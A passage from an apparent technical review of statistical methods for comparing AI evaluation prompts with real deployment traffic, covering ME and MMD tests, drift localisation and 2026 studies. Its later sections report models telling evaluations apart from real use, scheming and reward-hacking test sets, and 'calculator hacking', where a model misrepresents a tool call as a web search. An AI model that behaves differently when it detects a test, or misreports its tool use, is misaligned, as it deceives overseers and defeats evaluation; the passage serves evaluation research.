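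The method divides the reference sample into three parts. It uses the first to build several scores for how unusual an item is. Some measure similarity to locations picked from the reference, as in the ME test. Others measure distance from the reference average, distance to the nearest reference items, or how sparse the item's surroundings are. It uses the second part to put the scores on a common scale and to give more weight to those that are stable yet respond to small disturbances. To compute the test statistic, it averages each score over the query items, squares the averages, and takes their weighted sum. A permutation test on the query and the third part of the reference sets the threshold.

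On Blobs with 4,000 reference items and 20 query items, this test had a power of 52%, while the next best had 12%. With 50 query items the figures were 82% and 23%, and with 300 both reached 100%. In another experiment, the query items were images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool a classifier. When comparing four of these with 100 ordinary images, the test had a power of 97%, while the next best had 52%. However, the method needs a large reference. On Blobs with 100 reference items and 50 query items, its power was 8%, below the 12% of the best MMD test.

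If locations are learned from the reference alone and the evaluation set is the reference, no location can be of type B, because the evaluation set contains no type-B prompts. The distance scores might still flag such prompts as unusual, but no location would show the evaluator what they are.

Tian and colleagues consider a large store of historical data and a small new batch. For a widely used language model, the sizes are normally reversed. Evaluation sets often have only a few hundred or a few thousand items, as K-BrowseComp does, because someone has to write and check each one, while a popular service soon has far more traffic than that. This makes traffic the natural reference and the evaluation set the query. Swapping the roles doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, because the null hypothesis P = Q is symmetric. It also makes the blind spot less harmful, because locations picked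 from traffic can be of type B and can reveal what the evaluation set lacks.

Traffic is sometimes the smaller sample, such as when a pilot has only a few customers, a language is rarely used, privacy rules allow a service to keep only a small sample, or an alarm has to react within minutes. Before release, there may be no traffic at all.

The threshold also needs care when the sample sizes are very unequal. An analyst who wants to use all the traffic might drop the pairing in the ME test and estimate each sample's variance separately. Suppose that type B makes up 3% of both distributions and the evaluation set has 30 test items. About 40% of the time, the evaluation set will contain no type-B prompts. Its estimated variance is then zero, and with a million prompts in the other sample, λ is about 30,000, far above the threshold even though the distributions are the same. Setting the threshold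 by shuffling the labels avoids this error, because the shuffled evaluation sets also contain no type-B prompts about 40% of the time.

Even with the right threshold, the small sample limits what any test can detect. At location A, 200 evaluation items and 200 from traffic give an expected λ of 1.0, and unlimited traffic would raise it only to 2.0. For type B, the evidence is its absence from the evaluation set. If evaluation items were drawn with type B at its 3% share of traffic, a set of 50 would still contain none 22% of the time, and a set of 100 would contain none 5% of the time. With 50 evaluation items, an analyst therefore cannot show at the 5% level that the set underrepresents a type of prompt making up 3% of traffic, even if the analyst knows which location to test.

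## What a learned location says about where prompts differ

An evaluator who finds that traffic differs from the evaluation set will want to know where, so they can write the missing prompts. "Where" can mean at least four things, and the answers can differ for the same two samples. In the example with types A and B, type A falls from 50% of the evaluation set to 45% of traffic, and type B rises from 0% to 3%. All other prompts are type C, which rises from 50% to 52%. We also assume that only type-B prompts come with an attached file.

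| Meaning of "where" | Criterion | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Where the shift is largest | The biggest gap in share | Type A |
| Where the shift is most detectable | The biggest gap relative to sampling noise | Type B |
| Which inputs the shift affects | Every input whose share differs | Types A, B and C |
| Which features changed | Every property whose distribution differs | The type of request and the presence of a file |

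The ME test finds where the shift is most detectable, because λ measures each gap relative to its noise. A learned location at B is good evidence that P and Q differ, but an evaluator who looks only there will miss the larger change at A.

### Which inputs a shift affects

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, use a formal definition of the affected inputs. Pool the two samples, and let T record which sample an item X came from. The affected set is

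L = {x : P(T | X = x) ≠ P(T)},

where P(T) is the overall probability of each source (P here means "probability", not the evaluation distribution). An input belongs to L if seeing its content changes the odds on where it came from. With samples of equal size, those odds start at 50%. A type-A prompt has a 47% chance of coming from traffic, a type-B prompt 100% and a type-C prompt 51%, so all three types are in L.

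The definition counts any difference in a prompt's share, however small. Shares must add up to 100%, so a new type of prompt lowers the share of everything else. If traffic were the evaluation mix with 3% of type B added, every old prompt would have a 49% chance of coming from traffic, and L would contain every possible prompt. A useful list of affected inputs therefore also needs a minimum size of change.

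An analyst can't read L off the witness function, because the witness at a point also depends on changes in the frequency of similar prompts. Suppose coding prompts fall from 60% to 30%, essays rise from 30% to 60%, and medical prompts stay at 10%. Medical prompts are then outside L. But if their similarity is 0.5 to essays and 0.2 to coding prompts, the witness at a medical prompt is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.09, which is negative only because medical prompts resemble essays more than they resemble coding prompts.

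### The evidence that learned locations are readable

Jitkrittum and colleagues call their locations interpretable. Their evidence on real data is a set of word lists from the experiment on research papers and one averaged face from the experiment on photographs.

In the experiment on papers, a location has 2,000 coordinates, one for each word. The researchers ranked the words by the number of runs, out of 500, in which their coordinates were among the five largest in absolute value. For Bayesian inference against neuroscience, the top word stems were, in order, "spike", "markov", "cortex", "dropout", "recurr", "iii" and "gibb". Most of these fit the two subjects, since Gibbs sampling is a Bayesian method and neurons produce spikes. "iii" is presumably a Roman numeral that got through the filter for nouns.

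The top three words, "spike", "markov" and "cortex", are weaker evidence than they look because they were all on the keyword lists the researchers had used to sort the papers into groups by title. The test therefore recovered the researchers' own sorting rule. This is a reasonable check that the method works, but an evaluator comparing prompts does not know the rule in advance.

The other lists are less readable. For learning theory against neuroscience, the test detected the difference in 96% of runs, and the top ten stems were "polici", "interconnect", "hardwar", "decay", "histolog", "edg", "period", "basin", "inject" and "human". Few readers would guess the two topics from these. When both groups contained Bayesian papers, so that there was no difference to find, the procedure still produced a list, which included "collabor", "traffic", "permut" and "mask". Gradient ascent returns a location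 whether or not the groups differ, so a plausible list is no evidence of a difference.

As a control, Jitkrittum and colleagues also ranked the words with the smallest coordinates, which included "rhino", "kid" and "impostor". This control is weak because a rare word will have a coordinate near zero under almost any procedure. The list from the two Bayesian groups is a better control. Because the rankings use absolute values, the lists do not show which group used a word more.

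An evaluator will normally have one pair of samples and run the test once. The published lists pool 500 runs and rank the words without giving counts, so it is hard to tell how many of the five words from a single run would make sense. The face has the same problem, because it is the average of 500 learned images and averaging removes the noise of the individual runs. It emphasises the nose, the upper lip and the smile lines. The photographs were aligned, so each pixel covered roughly the same part of every face.

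Averaging can also fail when λ has several peaks, as it does for two normal distributions with different means. If half the runs end at the left peak and half at the right, the average location is the midpoint, where the witness is zero. It is safer to repeat the fit from several starting points and examine each location separately.

When a test uses more than one location, a rejection applies to all of them jointly. If an analyst uses locations at both A and B and λ exceeds 5.99, the test has shown that P and Q differ, but almost all of the evidence may come from B. To make a claim about each location, the analyst can compute λ separately for each on the test half and raise the threshold to account for the number of locations. At an overall level of 5%, the threshold is 5.02 for each of two locations and 6.63 for each of five. With 200 test items per sample, the expected λ is 6.2 at B and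 1.0 at A, so B would often exceed the threshold and A rarely would.

### From a location to a prompt

When the data are prompts, a learned location is a list of numbers, such as 384 embedding coordinates. Ordinary encoders can't convert these numbers back into text, and there may be no text with exactly that embedding. The evaluator therefore has to find the nearest prompts in both samples and work out what they have in common.

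The prompts nearest a learned location can be misleading, because the best location may lie far from typical data. Suppose embeddings are one-dimensional, and P and Q are normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 1. With a kernel width of 1, the squared gap divided by its variance is at most 0.44. A location at −3 with a kernel width of 3 raises this ratio to 0.51, although only about one evaluation prompt in 740 lies beyond −3. With these settings, the score rises gradually from right to left across both samples. An evaluator who read the ten nearest prompts would see the oddest items in the evaluation set, but the real difference is a small shift of the whole distribution.

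One precaution is to sample prompts with probability proportional to their similarity to the location, so the selection reflects everything that the kernel counted. Another is to allow only the embeddings of real prompts as locations. Tian and colleagues already pick theirs from the reference sample. This restriction may reduce the test's power somewhat, but it means every location corresponds to a text that somebody wrote.

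Even a clear set of neighbours needs interpreting. Ten traffic prompts near a location might all be about tax, but they might also all be long or all be written by non-native speakers. The evaluator's guess about what they share is a new hypothesis, which can be checked by counting how often the property appears in prompts that weren't used to form the guess.

### Differences that the representation hides

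A learned location can only reflect differences that the embedding preserves (premise 3). *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) points out that text has no known ground-truth distribution, so researchers must measure shift through proxies. Choosing a proxy means judging which differences count. *Beyond One Output* (2026) examines how people judge the variety of a language model's outputs and concludes that natural language has no agreed units of variation. One participant had asked for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always called Joe and the dog Fido, and the participant wondered whether the stories counted as similar.

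Suppose the evaluation set and traffic contain the same requests, such as "book me a flight to Lisbon", in the same proportions. In the evaluation, the model can only reply in text. In deployment, the operator's instructions also give it a web browser and a payment tool, so a mistake can cost the user money. If the analyst embeds only the user's message, P and Q are identical, and the analyst will find a difference no more often than the test's false-alarm rate, however many prompts they collect.

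Embedding the full input, including the instructions and tool descriptions, creates the opposite problem, because every deployment input then contains a long block of text that no evaluation input has. The test will reject almost at once, and the learned location will probably reflect only that block rather than what users ask. Comparing the user messages and the tool setups separately avoids this, but it misses changes in how the two are paired.

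An encoder may also drop surface details such as layout and tone, which a model could use to recognise an evaluation. To keep such differences, *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) trains a small classifier directly on the text. The classifier uses only two blocks of the GPT-2 architecture, to limit overfitting, and is meant to pick up grammar and style as well as content. Its score on held-out text measures how well it can tell two datasets apart. This is a useful second check on an embedding-based test, but it does not show where the datasets differ.

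### Features with names

If the coordinates have meanings of their own, a location is easier to read. Alibi Detect, a software library for drift detection, includes a detector that adapts the 2016 method to take advantage of this. As Seldon's *Spot-the-diff* explains, the detector trains a classifier of the form

logit p̂(x) = b₀ + b₁k(x, w₁) + … + b_J k(x, w_J),

where p̂(x) is the estimated probability that x comes from the new sample and not the reference, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Each location is the average reference item plus a learned difference, w_j = x̄ + d_j. The training penalises the absolute size of the entries of d_j, so an entry stays at zero unless it improves the classification. If b_j is positive, items similar to w_j are more likely to come from the new sample. A test on held-out items then decides whether the classifier has found a real difference.

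Seldon's *Interpretable drift detection with the spot-the-diff detector* gives two worked examples. In the first, the reference contained about 9,000 handwritten digits from 1 to 9, and the new sample contained 10,000 digits from 0 to 9. The learned difference, drawn as an image, was a zero, brighter than average around the ring and darker in the middle. In the second, the reference was half of a collection of 4,898 white wines. The detector reported no drift for the other half but reported drift for 1,599 red wines. The learned difference indicated that the white wines had more sulphur dioxide and residual sugar, and less chloride and sulphate.

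These results are readable because a pixel has a place in the image and sulphur dioxide is a familiar measurement. A single coordinate of a text embedding has no such meaning, so finding the few coordinates that differ would not explain how the prompts differ. For prompts, the method would need named features such as length, language, number of tools or presence of code, and it could then find differences only in the features someone had recorded. Seldon also warns that a stronger penalty can reduce the power to detect drift, and that several differences are harder to interpret than one because they interact.

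*Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison* (Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) presents a direct search for changed features, which the researchers distinguish from the problem of finding points where the distributions differ. They define the discriminating set as the variables left after removing the largest group that has the same joint distribution under P and Q and is independent of all the other variables. They prove that this set is unique.

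Their definition covers changes that a feature-by-feature comparison would miss. Suppose that half the prompts are in Spanish and half are medical in both samples. In the evaluation set, language and topic are unrelated. In traffic, all the Spanish prompts are medical and none of the English ones are, so the evaluation set has too few Spanish medical prompts. Separate checks of language and topic would find no difference, but the combination has changed, so both features belong to the discriminating set.

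To estimate the set, Mitsuzawa and colleagues give each variable a weight in the kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−(1/D) Σ a_d²(x_d − y_d)² / γ_d²).

Here D is the number of variables, γ_d puts variable d on a common scale, and a weight a_d of zero removes it from the comparison. They choose the weights to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard error, again with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The strength of the penalty determines how many variables keep a nonzero weight, and the right number isn't known in advance. One of their two solutions chooses the strength with the highest estimated power among those where a permutation test on the selected variables gives a low p-value. The other combines the results from many strengths, which takes more computation but works better on small samples.

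This approach is of little use on raw embeddings. The coordinates of a text embedding usually depend on one another, so under the definition the analyst could not remove any of them, and the discriminating set would include all 384 coordinates.

### A p-value for each prompt

To approximate the affected set L, Hinder and colleagues give every item its own p-value. Earlier methods mostly divide the data into small groups and test each group, which leaves few items per test. The new procedure has four steps:

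1. Draw items at random, with replacement, from the pooled samples, and train a classifier on them to predict which sample an item came from.
2. For each item that was left out of the draw, and for each source, find how many of the other left-out items from that source have an equally low or lower score for it. Add one to this count and to the number of those items, and divide.
3. Take the smaller of the two results as the item's p-value.
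4. Repeat many times, and take the median for each item.

If a traffic prompt gets a lower "evaluation" score than all 99 of the left-out evaluation prompts, its p-value in that round is 1/100. Any kind of classifier can be used. The left-out items serve for calibration, so no data have to be set aside permanently. Calibrating scores on held-out items this way is called conformal prediction.

An item counts as affected if either source can be ruled out, so using p-values from a single round at the 5% level would flag about 10% of items even if P = Q. Taking the median across rounds lowers this figure to the extent that the rounds disagree, but an evaluator who tests 10,000 prompts should still expect some to be flagged by chance.

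Hinder and colleagues tested the method only on images. On two easier datasets, with 60 images before the change and 60 after, of which 10 in total were affected, it beat the alternatives when the classifier was a small neural network. In a harder test, photographs of one kind of fish changed from facing one way to facing the other. No method did better than chance on this test until they used 250 images on each side, with 98 affected, and decision trees then worked better than the neural network. A straight boundary in the embedding space could separate the two directions, so the embedding contained the information, but it was hard to find with few examples. They leave the influence of the embedding to future work, and it may be the main question for prompts.

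### Differences described in words

A language model can also propose a description of the difference, and a statistical test can check it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues do this for the answers of two models in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), and trace the idea of describing differences between collections of text to Zhong and colleagues (2022). They group similar prompts and split each group into two parts. One model typically reads 20 pairs of answers from the first part and writes a sentence on how the two models differ. A second model then scores how well each answer from the other part fits that sentence, without being told which model wrote the answer. A description passes if the scores separate the two models' answers, after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

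To test the method, one copy of a model was instructed to adopt a persona, with 36 personas and four runs for each. Nearly 99% of the prompt groups produced a description that passed, but only 65% produced one that matched the persona. So in about a third of the groups, the description reliably distinguished the two sources without naming the actual cause. Descriptions that matched the persona separated the sources somewhat better, ranking a random pair of answers correctly 96% of the time, against 90% for the rest.

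When the method compares two models' answers, both models answer the same questions, so topic cannot explain a difference between the answers. Evaluation prompts and deployment traffic are not paired this way, so the description the model generates might cover only the most obvious change in topic. Comparing prompts on the same topic would reduce this risk.

Sparse autoencoders provide many named features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, run every text through one "reader" model and record which features appear anywhere in the text. They then subtract each feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other and list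 the features with the largest differences. Their autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which 61,521 have a written label.

One test of this used film descriptions of different genres and answers written in different tones, where the true difference was known. A language model compared the top five features with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related feature and 0 for an unrelated one. Scores averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. In comparisons of model outputs, having a language model read the texts and propose the differences cost two to eight times as much as this method.

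Evaluators face several problems. The software that Jiang and colleagues used accepted at most 2,048 tokens (word pieces), which is too few for many agent tasks. Some feature labels were wrong, so they relabelled the top 200 features before interpreting them. The company that built the autoencoder had also removed many features related to harmful content, so a comparison of safety prompts could miss the requests that matter most.

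Ranking features by the raw gap in frequency favours the largest shift over the most detectable one, so it would put A above B in the running example. Adding a significance test is possible, but correcting for so many features means it needs more prompts. If one feature marks type B, a test of that feature alone needs about 125 prompts per sample to reach its 5% threshold on average, while a test that corrects for all 61,521 labelled features needs about 790.

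*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that rephrasing a request can change which combination of features it activates. If evaluation authors write more formally than users do, features can therefore differ in frequency even when the requests are the same. The paper looks for features that respond in the same direction across most rewordings of a prompt, then checks them on new rewordings. An evaluator could use rewordings similarly to separate features that follow the phrasing from those that follow the request.

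### Locating a difference takes more data than detecting it

A simulation in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) shows how much harder it is to locate a change than to detect it. Each input belonged to one of five known categories, and the change was concentrated in two of them. Ba computed each category's contribution to the test statistic and listed the categories that contributed more than 40%. With 500 items per sample, the test already rejected the null hypothesis decisively, but the list contained exactly the right two categories only 61% of the time. This rose to 83% with 1,000 items and 98% with 5,000.

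These percentages deserve some caution. Ba also reports that the lists contained an average of 2.4 categories at 500 items, which is impossible because at most two categories can each contribute more than 40% of the total. Ba acknowledges that the 40% cut-off is a reporting choice, and it does not control the error rate for any single category.

The general point also follows from types A and B. With 200 test items per sample, the joint test at both locations detects a difference about 70% of the time. A test at A alone detects one only 17% of the time, even without a correction for testing two locations, so an analyst who lists the locations where the test detects a difference will name both at most 17% of the time. Detecting A 80% of the time at the corrected threshold would take about 1,900 test items per sample. This assumes that the analyst already knows the types, as Ba's simulation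 does. With raw prompts, the analyst has to discover the types from the same data.

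## Measured differences between evaluation prompts and real traffic

Three studies from 2026 measured differences between evaluation prompts and real traffic. They used average similarities, distances between collections of text, and a language model that guessed where each transcript came from. None of them used the ME test, and no published study appears to have run it on an evaluation set and deployment traffic.

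### Harmful requests and ordinary queries

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Kaur used only the first message of each conversation and removed duplicates. She represented the text in two ways, first by word frequencies, with more weight on distinctive terms, and then by a sentence encoder with 384 coordinates.

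The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 with word frequencies and 0.19 with the encoder. Their average similarity to real queries was about a third of that, at 0.057 and 0.055. The MMD, with a Gaussian kernel and the median bandwidth, also showed that the two groups were separate.

The threefold ratio partly reflects how narrow the benchmarks are. The formula for MMD² also needs the average similarity of real queries to one another, which Kaur does not give. Real queries range over recipes, homework and code, so two random ones may be no more alike than a real query and a benchmark prompt. In the three-type example, an evaluation set of only coding prompts would have a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.44 to the traffic, even though 30% of the traffic is about coding. Any narrow set is more similar to itself than to a broad set, even if it was taken from the broad set.

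Kaur also found that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (distances of 0.014 to 0.022) as they were from real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks together do not determine what deployment inputs look like. But the same distances make the gap between the benchmarks and real queries less remarkable, since two benchmarks written for much the same purpose differ by about as much.

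A list of harmful requests would be expected to differ from ordinary chat. LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, but deployment traffic also contains deliberate attacks, and Kaur states that the comparison does not bound the distance between the benchmarks and those attacks. A benchmark could be far from everyday queries and close to real attacks, which is what its designers want. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attack prompts, and Kaur knows of none.

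### How much traffic differs from other traffic

An evaluator could avoid the problem by sampling the evaluation set from real traffic, but a sample from one period may not represent the users of another. Seegmiller and Preum measured this shift in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework they call LENS.

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from users who got free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for sharing their chats. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first message of 479,000 English conversations from it and built 192 pairings of prompts that differed in time, type of user or place. They grouped users by how early they joined and how often they wrote. The places were nine cities, states and regions, from California to Krasnodar Krai in Russia.

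The main measure, MAUVE, divides the embedding space into regions and compares what share of each sample falls into each one. It runs from 0, for samples with almost nothing in common, to 1, for samples that match. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences the samples share. The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment on fine-tuned models.

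| What differs | Pairings | MAUVE | BLEU | Loss rate against oracle | Win rate against oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |
| Nothing (random split) | 72 | 0.96 | 0.57 | – | – |

The random splits show the values to expect when there is no real difference, much as shuffled labels do in a permutation test. On MAUVE, the differences between prompts from different times, users and places are all clearly larger than those between random splits. But the size of the difference depends on the measure. On BLEU, different user groups score close to a random split, and a measure based on how well a language model predicts the prompts did not distinguish these groups from a random split.

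The MAUVE of 0.05 between places is surprisingly low, and geography may not fully explain it. One example prompt from Paris is in French, although the data were supposed to be in English. Both examples from Massachusetts are requests for a "vividly detailed" story, and both examples given as typical of Pennsylvania are requests for a script about American college sport. These few examples aren't conclusive, but they suggest that a handful of heavy users may dominate some samples. If so, the score partly measures differences between those users, a problem that arises when many prompts come from the same person.

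MAUVE fell as the time between the two periods increased. To see what had changed, Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts, matching typical prompts from the earlier period with the least typical ones from the later period. The later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions. Because the pairs came from the extremes, they illustrate the kind of change but not how common it was.

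### Why the loss rates are not evaluation scores

The loss rates in the table measure the effect of fine-tuning on different prompts, which is not what an evaluator wants to measure. For each pairing, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned one copy of a model on prompts from, say, Tokyo, and another on prompts from California. They then gave both copies new prompts from California, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. An 88% loss rate means that the copy trained on California prompts, which they call the "oracle", won 88% of these comparisons.

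This is good evidence that a small model benefits from training on prompts like those it will receive. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each training set had 5,000 or 10,000 prompts. But an evaluator needs to know whether one fixed model scores differently on two sets of prompts, and the experiment does not compare those scores. The losing copy might have answered nearly all of California's prompts well, even if the oracle's answers were slightly better each time.

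The loss rates also don't track the measured shift. User groups differ less than time periods do on MAUVE, yet their loss rate is twice as high. Overlapping training data probably explains some of this. In the comparisons over time, the oracle's training pool includes all the earlier months that the other copy's data came from, so the two copies were trained on similar data. Different user groups and places, however, share no prompts.

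### Evaluation detection as a two-sample test

The largest of the three studies, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), used ChatGPT's production traffic to test an OpenAI method that replays real conversations using an unreleased model. It also tested whether a model could distinguish between transcripts of real traffic, replayed traffic and traditional evaluations. GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in all three, and a separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as production traffic or an evaluation.

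| Source of transcripts | Number | Labelled "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 300,000 | 5.38% |
| Replayed traffic | 224,000 | 5.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) | 1,000 | 100% |
| SWE-Bench (software tasks) | 3,000 | 100% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 360 | 98.89% |
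| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 809 | 99.51% |

The detector works as a two-sample classifier, with its label (1 for "evaluation", 0 for "production") as the witness function. It does not need half the sample set aside for training, because the model already learned what evaluations look like during its general training. But it will miss any difference that does not match what the model learned about evaluations.

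The gap between two rates is also a lower bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. For OpenAI-Proof QA, the evaluation the detector recognised least often, the gap is 98.89 − 5.38, or about 93.5 percentage points out of a possible 100. The two kinds of transcript therefore hardly overlap. Four transcripts from each source would usually be enough to show a difference, because about three times in four the detector would label all eight correctly, which gives a permutation p-value of about 3%.

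The rates for real and replayed traffic differ by only 0.26 points. If the transcripts are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.06 points, so a test would reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal. The difference is probably real but too small to matter, which is common with very large samples. The similar rates also don't prove that the replay is realistic in other respects. Both sets of conversations started from the same traffic, so only the final response could distinguish a replay from real traffic.

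Part of the separation between evaluations and real traffic comes from which products were sampled. The sample of real traffic excluded both Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. Requests like those in SWE-Bench and MonorepoBench would be most common in those two products, so for these benchmarks the comparison reflects the difference between coding agents and chat as well as the difference between tests and real use.

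A model that can identify an evaluation when asked may still not mention this in its reasoning unprompted. In SWE-Bench, a monitor reading GPT-5.2's reasoning found no statements about being in an alignment evaluation, although the detector labelled every transcript correctly. The monitor found such statements in 26.8% of the tests for scheming and 0.018% of real traffic.

### Checking the detector's cues

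Williams and colleagues read the detector's reasoning to see how it recognized evaluations. The detector relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. These cues amount to a description of the difference in words, so an evaluator can act on them directly. The real conversations that the detector mistook for evaluations came largely from people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork, so evaluations and real traffic come closest to overlapping there.

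These cues are guesses that need checking against counts, which *RealSWE* (2026) provides for the style of coding requests. In that study, 86.8% of real requests were casual, while 84.8% of the prompts in SWE-bench Verified and all those in SWE-bench Pro were formal. Just over half of the real requests (51.3%) were imperative, whereas about 89% of the benchmark prompts were declarative, like polished bug reports. Real and benchmark prompts did not differ consistently in how certain the writer sounded. An evaluator can use counts like these to decide what to rewrite in the benchmark prompts.

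Even a confirmed cue may reflect a prompt's format more than its purpose. Benchmarks usually have rigid templates, unlike chats, so a detector that recognised only templates would appear to recognise tests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies format and purpose independently. Its prompts include real user queries that a language model rewrote as strict benchmark items, and conversational prompts that stand in for an evaluation. A detector that flags the rewritten user queries is responding to format. An evaluator could run the same check on the solution.py cue by removing the filename and running the detector again.

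The detector also reads the model's responses, which can separate two samples even if the users' messages are the same. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge deployment transcripts written by each of the six. Although all the transcripts came from deployment, which model wrote them explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, and every judge found the transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most deployment-like. Replacing up to nine of the final messages with new ones written by the judge barely reduced the effect.

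From the second turn onwards, a model's input includes earlier replies, so releasing a new model can shift the deployment distribution even if users' behavior doesn't change. This is a problem for anyone who embeds whole conversations. Williams and colleagues largely avoided it by using GPT-5.2 for the responses in all three conditions.

Li and colleagues also obtained a weaker separation overall. They gave 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts to twelve models. Depending on the model, a random evaluation transcript ranked above a random deployment transcript 76% to 89% of the time, compared with at least 97% for OpenAI's detector. One likely reason is that 145 of the deployment transcripts were agent sessions, mostly coding, and so more like the evaluations. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing them for each one, lowered the models' scores by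 up to 8 percentage points, so a low score may mean that the analyst asked the wrong question.

### Replaying real conversations

The replay method, called deployment simulation, uses past traffic as the evaluation set. Williams and colleagues picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and kept each conversation up to that message (the prefix). A new model then wrote the next response, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of tools. After the new model's release, GPT-5 Thinking graded its real traffic in the same way, so the researchers could compare each forecast from the replayed conversations with the result in deployment. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026.

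OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5× for its forecasts, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The researchers compared replaying conversations with using OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half and both methods made a prediction, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Prompts selected for being difficult are a biased sample of traffic, so it makes sense that they predict ordinary rates less well.

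The method did less well against a simple baseline that assumes each rate stays the same as under the previous model. Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this baseline, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The forecasts were better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. The researchers also registered the hypothesis that the forecasts would beat Challenging Prompts. The final p-value was 0.047, but they say this should not count as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

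### Errors from inputs and errors from the environment

A replay can go wrong because the new model's users send different prompts, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these sources of error for GPT-5.4:

- **Prefixes:** They replayed conversations from GPT-5.2's users and from GPT-5.4's own users, with GPT-5.4 responding to both in the same simulated environment. Only the inputs differed.
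- **Environment:** They compared GPT-5.4's replayed responses to its own users' prompts with its responses in real deployment. Here the inputs came from the same source, and the difference lay in the pipeline and the tools.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much a change in real users' inputs alters a model's measured behaviour. It covers two similar models released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying it to a model with substantially new abilities.

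The worst actual forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer estimate. The researchers attribute the error mainly to the simulated environment and suspect that their pipeline for generating responses differed from the one used in production. A two-sample test on the users' messages would not have revealed this problem, because the messages were not the main source of the error.

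For agents, the environment is harder to reproduce because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Williams and colleagues studied this with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using a language model to simulate the tools' outputs. In another two-sample comparison, they gave a second model the same conversation with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it was right 88.4% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only network services, accuracy fell to 50.5%, about chance.

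That result is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds. Although they improved the judge too, a different one might notice other flaws. The simulator could also copy outputs from the original session, which helps less when a new model approaches the task differently.

### Whose traffic, and how rare a failure

OpenAI's production sample contained only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It also excluded Codex, the API, Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's employees and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining traffic. People probably choose Temporary Chats or refuse data sharing more often for sensitive matters, so the excluded conversations may differ from the sampled ones in ways that are relevant to safety.

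The method also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. For new kinds of misalignment, Williams and colleagues calculated a detection threshold of roughly 0.003%, at which a behaviour would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. This calculation assumes i.i.d. sampling. If a few users accounted for most of the cases, a sample could easily contain far fewer than 20.

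### Public conversations as a substitute

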